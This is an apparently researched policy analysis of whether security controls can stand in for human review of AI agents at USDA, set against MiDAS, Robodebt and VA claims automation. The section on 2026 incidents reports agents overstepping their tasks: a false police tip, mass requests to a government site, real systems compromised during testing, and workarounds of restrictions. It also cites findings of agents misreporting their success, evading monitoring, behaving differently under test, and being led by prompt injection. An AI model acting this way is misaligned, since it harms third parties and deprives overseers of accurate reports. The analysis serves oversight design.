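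The agent then asks to open the application. Under zero trust, being inside USDA's network does not entitle it to any access. *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert, Mitchell and Connelly, 2020), the standard federal description from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), divides the check among three components. A policy engine decides whether to grant the request, based on information such as who is asking and how sensitive the file is. A policy administrator carries out the decision by opening or closing the connection. A policy enforcement point stands between the agent and the file and lets through only approved traffic. Permission to open one file does not carry over to the next.

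Under least privilege, the system allows only the actions the agent's task requires. This agent can read the applications assigned to it and write in the recommendation field, but it cannot change a bank account number or issue a payment. Ordinary software enforces these limits, so they hold whatever the language model produces. A written instruction to the agent, such as "never change a bank account", is much weaker because it works only if the model follows it.

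The credit report has to come from outside USDA. In a network with a demilitarized zone, which has a firewall on each side, the agent sends its request to a server in the zone. That server contacts the credit company and passes the answer back. The loan database never accepts a connection from the internet, and an attacker who took over the server would still have to get through the inner firewall. USDA can also restrict outgoing traffic so the server can contact only the credit company and a few other approved addresses.

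Finally, the agent enters its recommendation, and the loan system records the agent's identity, the time, the file and the change. Continuous monitoring software collects these records from many systems and compares them with preset rules and past activity. If the agent opened 500 files in a minute, the software would alert the security staff.

Suppose the agent misread a $48,000 debt as $480,000 and recommended denying the loan. Its login was genuine, it opened a file it was allowed to open, the credit report came through the approved server, and the log is complete. Every control worked as designed. If the recommendation takes effect without a loan officer reading the file, the farmer is denied the loan because of that error.

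| Measure | Failure it limits | Failure it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | An agent damaging systems or data its task does not require | A wrong decision within its task |
| Zero trust | An impostor, or a stolen key, gaining wide access from inside the network | A mistaken request from a genuine agent |
| Demilitarized zone | Outsiders connecting directly to internal systems | Errors inside the network, and harmful messages sent by an approved route |
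| Continuous monitoring | Unusual activity going unnoticed for months | Errors that resemble normal work, and alerts nobody reads |

### Fitting the controls to agents

NIST designed most of these controls for people and conventional software, and in 2025 it began adapting them to agents. Its August 2025 concept paper on control overlays for AI systems proposed adapting the government's existing security controls to several uses of AI, with separate versions for single agents and groups of agents. In a February 2026 concept paper, NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence asked how an organization can establish least privilege for an agent when it may not be able to predict what the agent will need to do.

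A payroll program performs the same steps every month, so an administrator can list the permissions it needs, but an agent chooses its steps as it goes. If its permissions are too narrow, it will keep stopping and handing work back to staff, which uses up the time it was supposed to save. If they are too broad, an error can spread further. Permissions are easiest to set when the task is narrow, so the "minimal role" in Rojas's proposal may be more important than the "minimal privileges".

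Permissions that look harmless to an administrator examining them one at a time can also be dangerous together. An agent that may read private files and may email an auditor can send the auditor the wrong file, as in the example from Hossain's experiment. Agents also read material that outsiders have written, and a loan application could contain hidden text telling the agent to recommend approval, which security specialists call prompt injection. Zero trust would not necessarily stop it, because the request still comes from the genuine agent. Least privilege would at least prevent the text from getting the agent to issue a payment.

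### Limiting access and checking correctness

A simple formula separates what the controls can do from what they cannot:

total harm = actions per day × share that are wrong × days until someone stops them × harm per wrong action

Least privilege puts the most damaging actions out of the agent's reach, a cap limits how many actions it can take, and monitoring shortens the time until someone steps in. But none of these measures lowers the share of permitted actions that are wrong, which depends on the AI system, the information it receives and any check on its answers.

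Monitoring can catch some wrong decisions indirectly, if staff set it to look for unusual patterns in the results. Suppose a lending office has long denied 20 percent of applications, and an agent then handles 1,000 similar ones. The office would expect about 200 denials, with a standard deviation of about 13 (√(1,000 × 0.2 × 0.8)). A total of 250 would be about four standard deviations above that, and a good monitoring system should raise an alert.

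But suppose the agent denies 50 farmers who deserve loans and approves 50 who do not. The total is still 200, so no alert goes out, even though one decision in ten is wrong. Someone has to compare the decisions with the files to find the errors.

USDA could automate part of that comparison. A conventional program could recalculate the applicant's debts from the original documents and stop any recommendation that did not match. A second AI system could look for evidence in the file that the first did not use. Anthropic's automated check on commands blocked far more of the dangerous ones than human testers did, which shows that this kind of substitute can outperform people. However, judging whether a farm can repay a loan is a different problem from judging whether a command is dangerous. Will reported that Rojas called for better vendor tools, which might include such checks.

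### The incidents of 2026

The best public evidence on poorly contained agents comes from AI companies. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, describes four kinds of unintended action by its Claude models on real websites and servers. They included running commands on a server through a software flaw, submitting sensitive forms and accessing data that required a fee. Some of the sites belonged to federal, state and local government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal and said it had notified each agency involved.

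One of the forms belonged to the Philadelphia police. On 18 July, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, one of which was about an unsolved homicide. The model submitted a tip saying that it might have information and had seen someone matching the description nearby. The page contained no description, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

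The police learned of the false tip only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). They then found it in the website's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that nobody had forwarded it to investigators. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that the police criticized Anthropic for taking two months to report it. They called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". Anthropic notified them 81 days after the tip was submitted.

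This case is close to the loan example. The tip form was open to the public, so the model did not need to break into anything. Anthropic had forbidden it to log in, open accounts, buy anything, give out personal data or send anything destructive, but Bot Mutiny quotes the company as saying that "the instructions did not rule out form submissions". Longer instructions might have prevented this tip. But an agent that legitimately files reports with the police would need permission to use such forms, and then only checking the content could distinguish a true report from an invented one.

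The records were also complete enough for both Anthropic and the police to find the tip once they looked. *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic found most of its cases in a review of stored transcripts that began in July and initially concentrated on cybersecurity tests. Anthropic later widened the review to other runs with possible internet access. A log entry that goes unread for twelve weeks is still good evidence for an investigation, but it does little to protect the person affected. If a lending agent wrongly denied one farmer each working day, that delay would leave nearly 60 wrong denials, many of them too late to fix before planting.

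OpenAI similarly disclosed on 25 September that its agents had used two Securities and Exchange Commission websites and Census Bureau data in unexpected ways, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* (2026). OpenAI said the information was public and found no sign that the agents had used the commission's credentials or changed its data. Most of the activity it had reviewed so far was routine research, in which agents consulted public websites to answer questions.

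The same day, the AI research lab Transluce said that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack an Education Department website. *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) dates the attempt to 17 June, when agents sent the site more than 200,000 requests. The researchers told the department 100 days later, on 25 September. The department found no impact on its website or databases, and the researchers found no case of agents obtaining non-public information. They also found aggressive data collection on sites of the White House, several other federal bodies and five states, though they could not clearly attribute all of it to OpenAI.

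The agents on the Education Department's site seem to have been looking up school statistics. Cable and colleagues matched the requests to a question in a public test of web research, which suggests that nobody had asked the agents to hack anything. If so, an agent with an ordinary clerical task can exceed its role when the task proves difficult. Anthropic describes most of its own cases similarly. According to Fortune, the company calls this "persistence", meaning that the model works around a restriction instead of stopping when it cannot finish a task.

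### How far the incidents count against Rojas

These incidents support him in one respect. Most of them happened because the agents could reach the open internet, which a USDA agent that resets passwords doesn't need. If USDA allowed it to contact only the account system and the help desk's ticket system, it could not submit a tip to the police or send 200,000 requests to another department. Least privilege and a restricted outgoing connection would probably have prevented most of the known harm without anyone approving any of the agents' actions.

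But network separation depends on correct setup. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that models in cybersecurity tests gained unauthorized access to real systems, which Anthropic disclosed in July 2026. According to Axios, a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that the testers had told the model it was in a simulation with no internet access. Anthropic found four such incidents, all in tests built by the same outside partner.

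A department that relies on contractors could easily make the same kind of mistake, so testing each agent's actual access after every change is more useful than confidence in "a great demilitarized zone."

Separation may also have to withstand more capable agents than the designers expected. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organizations in 9 of 43 runs of a UK AI Security Institute test published on 4 August. The institute had deliberately enabled internet access, and the usual cyber safeguards were off. In December, the institute reported that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had compromised its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. Safeguards were off in those runs too, there were no active defenders, and a setup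 error gave the models extra starting access.

Those conditions differ greatly from those at a USDA help desk, where an agent would have its safeguards on and would not be told to attack anything. Anthropic considers the misconduct in its cybersecurity tests unlikely in ordinary use and says the models never tried to conceal evidence of their actions. But the false police tip came from a harmless task, so Anthropic's assessment is more reassuring about attacks on other systems than about unwanted actions in general.

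Some evidence also suggests that agents behave better in real use than in tests. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found that, during long tasks, all six models they studied responded better to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in real use than in comparable safety tests. The gap was largest for the models that most often misunderstood what a test was for. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it the test's correct purpose and telling it an incorrect one shifted its results substantially in opposite directions.

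The study comes from OpenAI, which has an interest in showing that its products behave well for customers. Even taken at face value, it shows that test results can be misleading, depending on how the model interprets the task. USDA would need to measure how often its agents make errors on its own work, because it can't learn that from the worst test results or a vendor's assurances.

### Who reads the alerts

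Monitoring replaces many approvals with fewer alerts, but someone still has to review the alerts. Suppose AI agents at a help desk resolve 1,000 tickets a day in 20 steps each, for a total of 20,000 actions. If 10 of these are harmful, and the monitoring software flags 90 percent of harmful actions and 1 percent of harmless ones, it will produce 9 real alerts and about 200 false ones. Reading them at 5 minutes each would take 2.9 people working six productive hours a day, compared with 56 people to approve every action at a minute each.

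Rojas is therefore right that monitoring saves a lot of labor, but only about one alert in 23 is real, and people become less careful when real problems are rare. More accurate software would help more than extra staff would. If it flagged only 0.1 percent of harmless actions, it would produce about 29 alerts a day, nearly a third of them real, and one person could read them all in under three hours.

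The calculation covers only working hours. To have one person on duty around the clock, a department needs at least 4.2 full-time employees (168 hours a week ÷ 40), and more once it allows for leave. USDA could instead have the software stop the agent and hold the alert until morning. That would be fine for a printer problem, but stopping an agent that defends the network could help an intruder.

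A system can produce more logs than people could read. The Next Web reports that Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts. Reading them at one minute each would take about 6,000 people a year, if each read for six hours a day on 220 working days. Software has to do nearly all of this work, and people examine only the cases it picks out. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes an automated monitor that blocks an attempt to leave a test environment, ends the task and alerts a human.

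A monitor also needs testing before anyone relies on it. According to Rijo, Anthropic says its new tools blocked every case in the October report, but tools that stop known failures may still miss new ones. Anthropic apparently recognized this risk, because it switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that the monitoring worked reliably. USDA could likewise show that a monitor catches planted errors before expanding the agent's permissions.

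Rojas also wanted the agents to report back, but an agent's own report is weaker evidence than a log. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) studied 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. In about 2 percent, the agent seriously misrepresented its success. One agent said it had finished updating a set of tests after deleting one it could not convert. If help-desk agents did this at the same rate, 1,000 tickets a day would produce about 20 seriously misleading reports. Help-desk work differs from coding, so its rate could be higher or lower.

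Zhang also found severe attempts to evade monitoring in about 2 percent of sessions. Least privilege is a good remedy for part of this problem. If the loan system writes the log and the agent has no permission to edit it, staff can compare the agent's claims with what it did. The log would show whether an agent reset a password, but not whether the person who requested the reset owned the account.

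USDA seems some way from having the really good risk management framework that Rojas set as a condition, since most of its AI uses in operation lacked formal authorization when its inspector general checked. The staff who would authorize the agents, configure their permissions and answer the alerts would come largely from the IT office, which has shrunk.

### Where the approach works

The case for Rojas's approach is strong when four conditions hold. First, the task must be narrow enough for staff to list the permissions it needs. Second, errors must do little damage and be reversible. Third, waiting for approval must either do harm or be a greater burden than the occasional mistake. Fourth, the log must be complete enough for somebody to find and undo every wrong action, including those discovered weeks later.

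Under these conditions, security controls can be better than human approval. Anthropic's testers let through most of the dangerous commands they saw. If the administrator has set permissions correctly, an agent without permission to delete files cannot delete them, even late in the day when a human approver is tired.

Blocking suspicious network connections is the task best suited to these substitutes for review, because it is urgent and reversible, and the log lists the connections the agent blocked. The agent should have permission only to block connections, so that a faulty or hijacked agent cannot also change the firewall's rules or erase the log.

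Password resets for ordinary accounts fit nearly as well, with staff checking a sample afterwards. A conventional program should confirm the employee's identity before the agent can act, because the main danger is an impostor, who may fool the agent more easily than a fixed procedure. The agent should have no permissions over accounts that give access to sensitive systems, and a person should handle those resets.

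Limited permissions and monitoring do not work as substitutes for human review of farm loan denials, because the harm comes from a decision the agent is allowed to make, and security software cannot distinguish a wrong denial from a correct one. Least privilege is still worthwhile, since it can keep an agent from seeing other farmers' records or releasing money. If the agent can only draft a denial, and the loan system requires a loan officer's approval to issue it, the permissions support human review instead of replacing it.

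In meat inspection, the main risk is that the software will fail to flag a contaminated carcass, and these controls do little to prevent that. They can stop the software from altering inspection records or halting a production line. But failing to flag a bad carcass breaks no rule and triggers no alert, so the log will look normal unless an inspector has also examined some of the carcasses that the software passed.

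## Government programs that removed or kept human review

Michigan let software decide unemployment fraud cases, and Australia let it decide welfare debts, before any employee looked at them. Both governments wanted to save or recover money, and both later compensated people they had wrongly accused. The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) has lost more than 2,000 claims staff but still has an employee make each disability decision, with mixed results.

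The Michigan and Australian systems matched records and applied fixed rules, which is much simpler than what today's AI does. They are evidence of what can happen when an agency removes human review, but not of how accurate current models are.

### Michigan's unemployment fraud system

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency was under severe financial pressure when it automated. Unemployment in the state peaked at 15.3 percent after the 2008 crisis, and by 2010 the agency owed the federal government $3.8 billion, according to the University of Michigan (2024). In October 2013 the agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), and the state laid off many of the agency's staff.

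MiDAS checked for discrepancies between claimants' and employers' reports. Claimants alleged in a federal lawsuit, *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics*, that the system then sent questionnaires to people's online accounts, which many no longer checked, and issued a fraud finding against anyone who did not answer within ten days. Government Technology reports that the system ran without human backup until August 2015 and decided cases dating back to 2007.

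After a finding, the state could immediately take a person's wages and tax refunds, and it charged a penalty of 400 percent, according to a document on the Maryland General Assembly's website. Someone accused of wrongly taking $3,000 could have to repay it and pay a $12,000 penalty.

MiDAS flagged 53,633 cases of fraud by mid-2015, and the state reviewed some of them and found that 93 percent of those were wrong, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). The agency acknowledged about 20,000 false accusations from the period when the system ran without human backup. The Maryland document gives a higher figure of about 34,000 false findings, or 85 percent of the 40,195 cases that the algorithm decided alone. Bridge Michigan reports that the system flagged 40,000 people with valid claims.

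The main safeguard was the right to appeal a finding within 30 days, but the state's auditor general found that the agency had never notified many of the people accused, Michigan Public (2016) reported. Only 8 percent of appealed findings were upheld, but people who did not know about the accusation could not appeal in time.

In fall 2015 the agency said that employees would start double-checking the system's findings, according to FOX 17 (2016). Legal remedies took longer. The state agreed to reforms in 2017. In July 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled in *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* that claimants could seek damages for violations of their constitutional right to due process, and the state settled for $20 million that fall. The state has also awarded a $78 million contract to replace MiDAS.

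### Australia's Robodebt

Australia's Department of Human Services proposed the scheme later known as Robodebt to recover welfare overpayments going back to the 2010–11 financial year. The government adopted it as a budget measure in 2015. Welfare recipients reported their income every two weeks, while the tax office held a yearly total. Robodebt often divided the yearly total evenly across the year and treated the result as the person's actual earnings for each two-week period.

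Averaging annual income works only for people with steady earnings. A casual worker might earn A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lose the job and claim benefits for the other half. The year's A$26,000 averages A$1,000 a fortnight, so the calculation implies A$1,000 of hidden income in each of the 13 fortnights on benefits, even though the worker correctly reported earning nothing. The social policy researcher Peter Whiteford, who reported to the later public inquiry, wrote in The Conversation that averaging was especially unsuitable for students, because the tax year and the academic year do not coincide.

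Before Robodebt, the department's staff treated a mismatch with tax records as a lead and could ask an employer for pay records before claiming a debt. Robodebt largely dropped that step and left recipients to explain the mismatch, sometimes years later. If they could not, the program used their average income to calculate the debt.

The scheme faced heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, but the government kept using averages as the sole basis for debts until November 2019, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview by Australia's financial regulator, APRA. During that time, an administrative tribunal rejected averaging in many cases, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. Each ruling could help the person who had appealed, but the department kept sending the same kind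 of debt notice to others.

In its July 2023 report, a Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, called Robodebt a "crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Prime Minister Albanese quoted this passage in his response, *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. The commission also heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices. It criticized outside watchdogs too, including the Commonwealth Ombudsman's office (barnoldlaw, *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings*, 2023).

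The government had wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, an average of about A$2,000 each, according to The New Daily (2023). A 2020 settlement was worth A$1.2 billion, mostly in refunds and canceled debts, and included A$112 million in compensation. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million in compensation.

### Veterans Affairs in 2026

VA paid more than $195 billion in disability compensation to over 6.9 million veterans and family members in fiscal 2025, according to *VA Disability Benefits*, congressional testimony by GAO's chief scientist (Thomas, 2026). GovCIO Media's *VA Uses Automation, AI to Process Record Benefits Claims* reports that the department processed a record 3 million compensation and pension claims in fiscal 2025, and 1,418,000 disability claims in fiscal 2026 by 22 March.

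The VA's main claims tool, Automated Decision Support, searches a veteran's records and summarizes the evidence. For a Navy veteran, for example, it can check whether they were close enough to certain coasts to qualify for benefits, then show the employee which conditions they meet. Margarita Devlin, a senior VA benefits official, said the AI "does not make any decisions and will not deny a claim", according to Government Executive's *AI is helping VA speed up claims processing* (2026).

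VA officials said at a July 2026 hearing that AI would not replace human claims processors (Robles, 2026, *AI won't replace human claims processors, VA officials say*). Lawmakers doubted that enough processors remained. Representative Nikki Budzinski said that VA had lost 2,700 claims examiners since January 2025 and that "the lack of personnel cannot be solved by letting the computer do the work", according to FedScoop's *VA's AI use to fix disability claims backlog sparks concerns from Congress*. Three months later, Rojas said nearly the opposite.

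Katz (2026), in *The VA’s Race to Shrink Its Backlog Is Leading to ‘Egregious’ Mistakes*, puts the loss slightly lower, at 2,400 processors, and reports that benefits staff had fallen by 15 percent. Yet the average time to process a claim dropped from 141 days in January 2025 to 81 by April 2026, and later to 77, according to U.S. Medicine. This is good evidence that a department can lose many staff and still have a person make each decision. But VA had hired more than 10,000 processors between 2021 and 2024, and it made the remaining staff work up to 25 hours of overtime a month, according to The War Horse, a news site that covers the military and veterans.

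### How accurate VA's decisions are

In spring 2026 VA reported that it decided 94 percent of individual medical issues correctly, against a target of 98 percent, but that 83.31 percent of whole claims were free of errors. The two figures are compatible because one claim can cover several conditions. If each issue has an independent 94 percent chance of being correct, a claim with three issues has an 83 percent chance of being error-free (0.94^3). At the reported rate of 83.31 percent, about 237,000 of the 1,418,000 disability claims would contain at least one error.

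It is hard to tell how much of this comes from the software. Jason Anderson, a former claims rater, told The War Horse that the tool was "really hit or miss" and that he often had to find what it had missed. Budzinski said some examiners felt more like an "unpaid software tester". In November, *As the VA leans on automation, errors in veterans' claims soar* (Hogan, 2026) reported that employees said the tool's mistakes could delay or deny benefits. By VA's own figures, accuracy improved from about 79 percent of claims in 2024 while its use of automation grew. But VA checks for a limited list of errors, and an official in its inspector general's office told Katz that the office finds a higher error rate.

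A 2023 inspector general's review better shows what happens when staff rely on the tool's summaries. Of 60 summaries for claims involving high blood pressure, about 28 were deficient, and the inaccuracies led employees to make wrong decisions on more than a quarter of the 60 claims. More than half of the deficient summaries therefore led to a wrong decision even though a person decided every claim, as one would expect from automation bias. VA has since improved the tool, and the inspector general accepted its progress in December 2025, so the rate may now be much lower.

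People also make many mistakes without help from AI. *Review of VBA's Processing of Adverse Actions for Service-Connected Disability Compensation*, by the Department of Veterans Affairs Office of Inspector General (VA OIG, 2026), estimates that processors made at least one error in 34 percent of cases about reducing a veteran's compensation in 2024. Another VA OIG inspection (2026) found that in two categories, 37 percent of employees' overrides of VA's software were unwarranted or lacked a proper justification, although they cost only about $67,200.

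VA OIG's *Inadequate Oversight Allowed a Senior Benefits Representative to Inaccurately Authorize Thousands* (2025) describes an employee in Philadelphia who gave final approval to about 85,300 claims in three years, roughly 19 times the national average for the job. The employee spent an average of 4.7 minutes on each claim, compared with about 21 minutes for others in the same role. Inspectors reviewed a sample of 32 of the employee's decisions from a six-month period and found errors in 27.

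VA considers this final approval the last line of defense against errors. The employee supplied over 35 percent of the office's annual completion goal, which counted toward the office director's performance rating. A district director warned that it was "not physically possible" to do the job properly at the employee's speed, but the office's leaders continued to support the employee. Quality reviewers usually checked three random cases a month, less than 1 percent of the employee's work, and the employee passed. Veterans would have lost very little protection if VA had removed this employee from the process.

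### Claims that VA grants without a person

VA grants monthly payments to some relatives of veterans who died from a service-related condition without an employee examining the claim. Software extracts data from documents such as the death certificate, applies fixed rules and sends the decision letter. If the rules do not support a grant, the claim goes to an employee, so the software cannot deny a claim by itself. Robert Orifici, VA's acting deputy chief information officer, told Congress in July that a trained employee decides "every disability claim", but that statement did not cover these payments.

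The results are better than Michigan's or Australia's, though still flawed. According to VA OIG's *Review of Automated Decisions for Veterans’ Service-Connected Death Claims* (2026), the evidence supported most of about 8,100 automated grants in the year to August 2024. At least 2 percent led to improper payments, totaling at least $2.7 million. The central estimate was about 5 percent, but inspectors used the lower figure because their sample of 160 contained only nine such cases. Some errors also hurt survivors, such as a failure to pay for a caregiver.

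Nearly all the decisions or letters had a legal or procedural flaw, such as an incomplete list of the evidence. VA disputed this, saying its automated decisions met all legal requirements. MeriTalk reports that a separate review of automated death-benefit claims also found errors, in 83 percent of 12,500 cases.

The missing evidence lists show that reporting a problem to staff may not get it fixed. An analyst reported the problem in April 2020, but the responsible office closed the report that month without changing the software. Inspectors found similar errors in decisions from fall 2025. VA's quality reviewers had not corrected the problem because their checklist for automated claims focused on whether the software followed its rules and granted the right claims, and did not cover everything the law required in a letter.

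### Who could have caught an error

The programs differ most in when somebody could catch an error and who had to produce the evidence.

| Program | Who could catch an error | When | Who had to prove the case |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiDAS | The accused claimant, through an appeal | Within 30 days of the finding | The claimant, to overturn the fraud finding |
| Robodebt | The welfare recipient, then a tribunal | After the department had questioned the recipient's income | The recipient, often with old pay records |
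| VA disability claims | The claims processor, then quality reviewers and appeal bodies | Before the decision, and again afterward | The veteran, but VA must help find evidence and decide evenly balanced cases in the veteran's favor |
| VA automated survivor grants | Quality reviewers and inspectors | After payment | The survivor, but only an employee can deny the claim |

Michigan and Australia left most of the checking to people who had little information and often little money. A claimant could not easily see how the software had reached its result, and a former casual worker might no longer have pay slips from five years earlier. M-25-21 requires timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate, but this would not necessarily prevent the same problem, because both programs also allowed appeals.

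VA's process is fairer, but many errors still get past every check before a case reaches court. The federal court that hears veterans' appeals received more than 10,000 in fiscal 2025, and 9,600 of them contained errors, Katz reports. Veterans are more likely to appeal decisions that look wrong, so these figures are weak evidence of the error rate for claims in general.

### Bad rules and missing reviewers

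One objection to using these cases against Rojas is that their faults lay in bad rules or unlawful policy, not in missing reviewers. Robodebt supports this objection. *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* found that income averaging, as the scheme used it, was neither accurate nor lawful. An employee told to average incomes would have produced the same false debts more slowly. Tribunal members identified the fault, but the government continued the scheme anyway.

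But the bad rule and the removal of staff review are hard to separate. Averaging was useful to the department because it avoided collecting pay records for each fortnight. If staff had still needed to obtain those records before claiming a debt, they would have seen that many debts did not exist. Removing staff from the process also let the department send far more notices than they could have prepared by hand.

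Michigan also reviewed about 28,000 fraud findings in which people had played some part, and the error rate was lower but still significant, according to Government Technology. Employees therefore seem to have reduced errors without fixing the underlying problem. The comparison is imperfect because the cases that reached an employee may have differed from the rest.

A staff shortage does not explain why Michigan took so long to discover the problem. If 93 percent of findings are wrong, an employee who properly checks ten at random should expect about nine to be false. Even an agency with very few employees can check ten cases before it starts seizing wages. Reviewing every finding might have been too expensive, but a small test would have shown that MiDAS was unfit to run without human review.

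Good rules can also produce mostly false accusations when fraud is rare, as in the help-desk example. VA uses AI to look for thieves who redirect veterans' payments to other bank accounts, and says that one or two in every 1,000 account changes are fraudulent. If 1.5 in every 1,000 were fraudulent and the software were as accurate as the help-desk monitoring, about 88 percent of its flags would be false. That is close to MiDAS's error rate, but VA sends the flags to investigators instead of treating them as findings of fraud.

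Today's AI could probably avoid some of the old mistakes. It can read a pay slip, and it might well recognize that a yearly average doesn't show what someone earned in a particular fortnight. However, Robodebt and MiDAS used fixed rules that repeated the same errors, and repeated errors are easy to find in a small sample and correct in bulk. An AI agent may make different errors in different cases, so an agency would need a larger sample to find them.

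### How far the cases apply to USDA's IT work

MiDAS and Robodebt are weak evidence against letting AI agents handle the IT tasks that Rojas oversees, because an employee whose password reset fails notices quickly and does not have to disprove an accusation. The two cases are more relevant to decisions about farm loans and benefits. Least-privilege access and a complete log would not have prevented either scandal, because the software did what its agency had authorized.

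Some IT tasks resemble Michigan's use of MiDAS, especially those that involve accusing someone. If security software flagged a farmer's account as fraudulent, locked it and sent the explanation to the same account, the farmer might never see it, just as some people never saw the MiDAS questionnaire. USDA could still let an agent lock the account immediately, since a thief might otherwise empty it. But the department should contact the farmer another way and have an employee examine the evidence before it concludes that the account is fraudulent.

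Routine record-keeping can also be riskier than it looks. A VA system for tracking appeals wrongly closed cases without telling the veterans, according to U.S. Medicine, and as many as 90,000 appeals closed between 1995 and 2025 could be reopened. Closing a case is an ordinary database update that staff can reverse in seconds if they know about it, but many of these veterans waited years for an answer. An agent that closes help-desk tickets would cause less harm, but USDA should still have it notify the person who opened the ticket and let them reopen it.

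VA's experience with human approval applies more directly to Rojas's work. The Philadelphia employee had the authority to stop a bad decision but worked too fast to use it, and the same could happen to an IT employee who approves hundreds of an agent's commands a day. VA's survivor claims are a less useful model for farm loans. USDA could likewise keep software from denying loans, but letting it grant them by itself would be harder to justify because farmers have to repay them.
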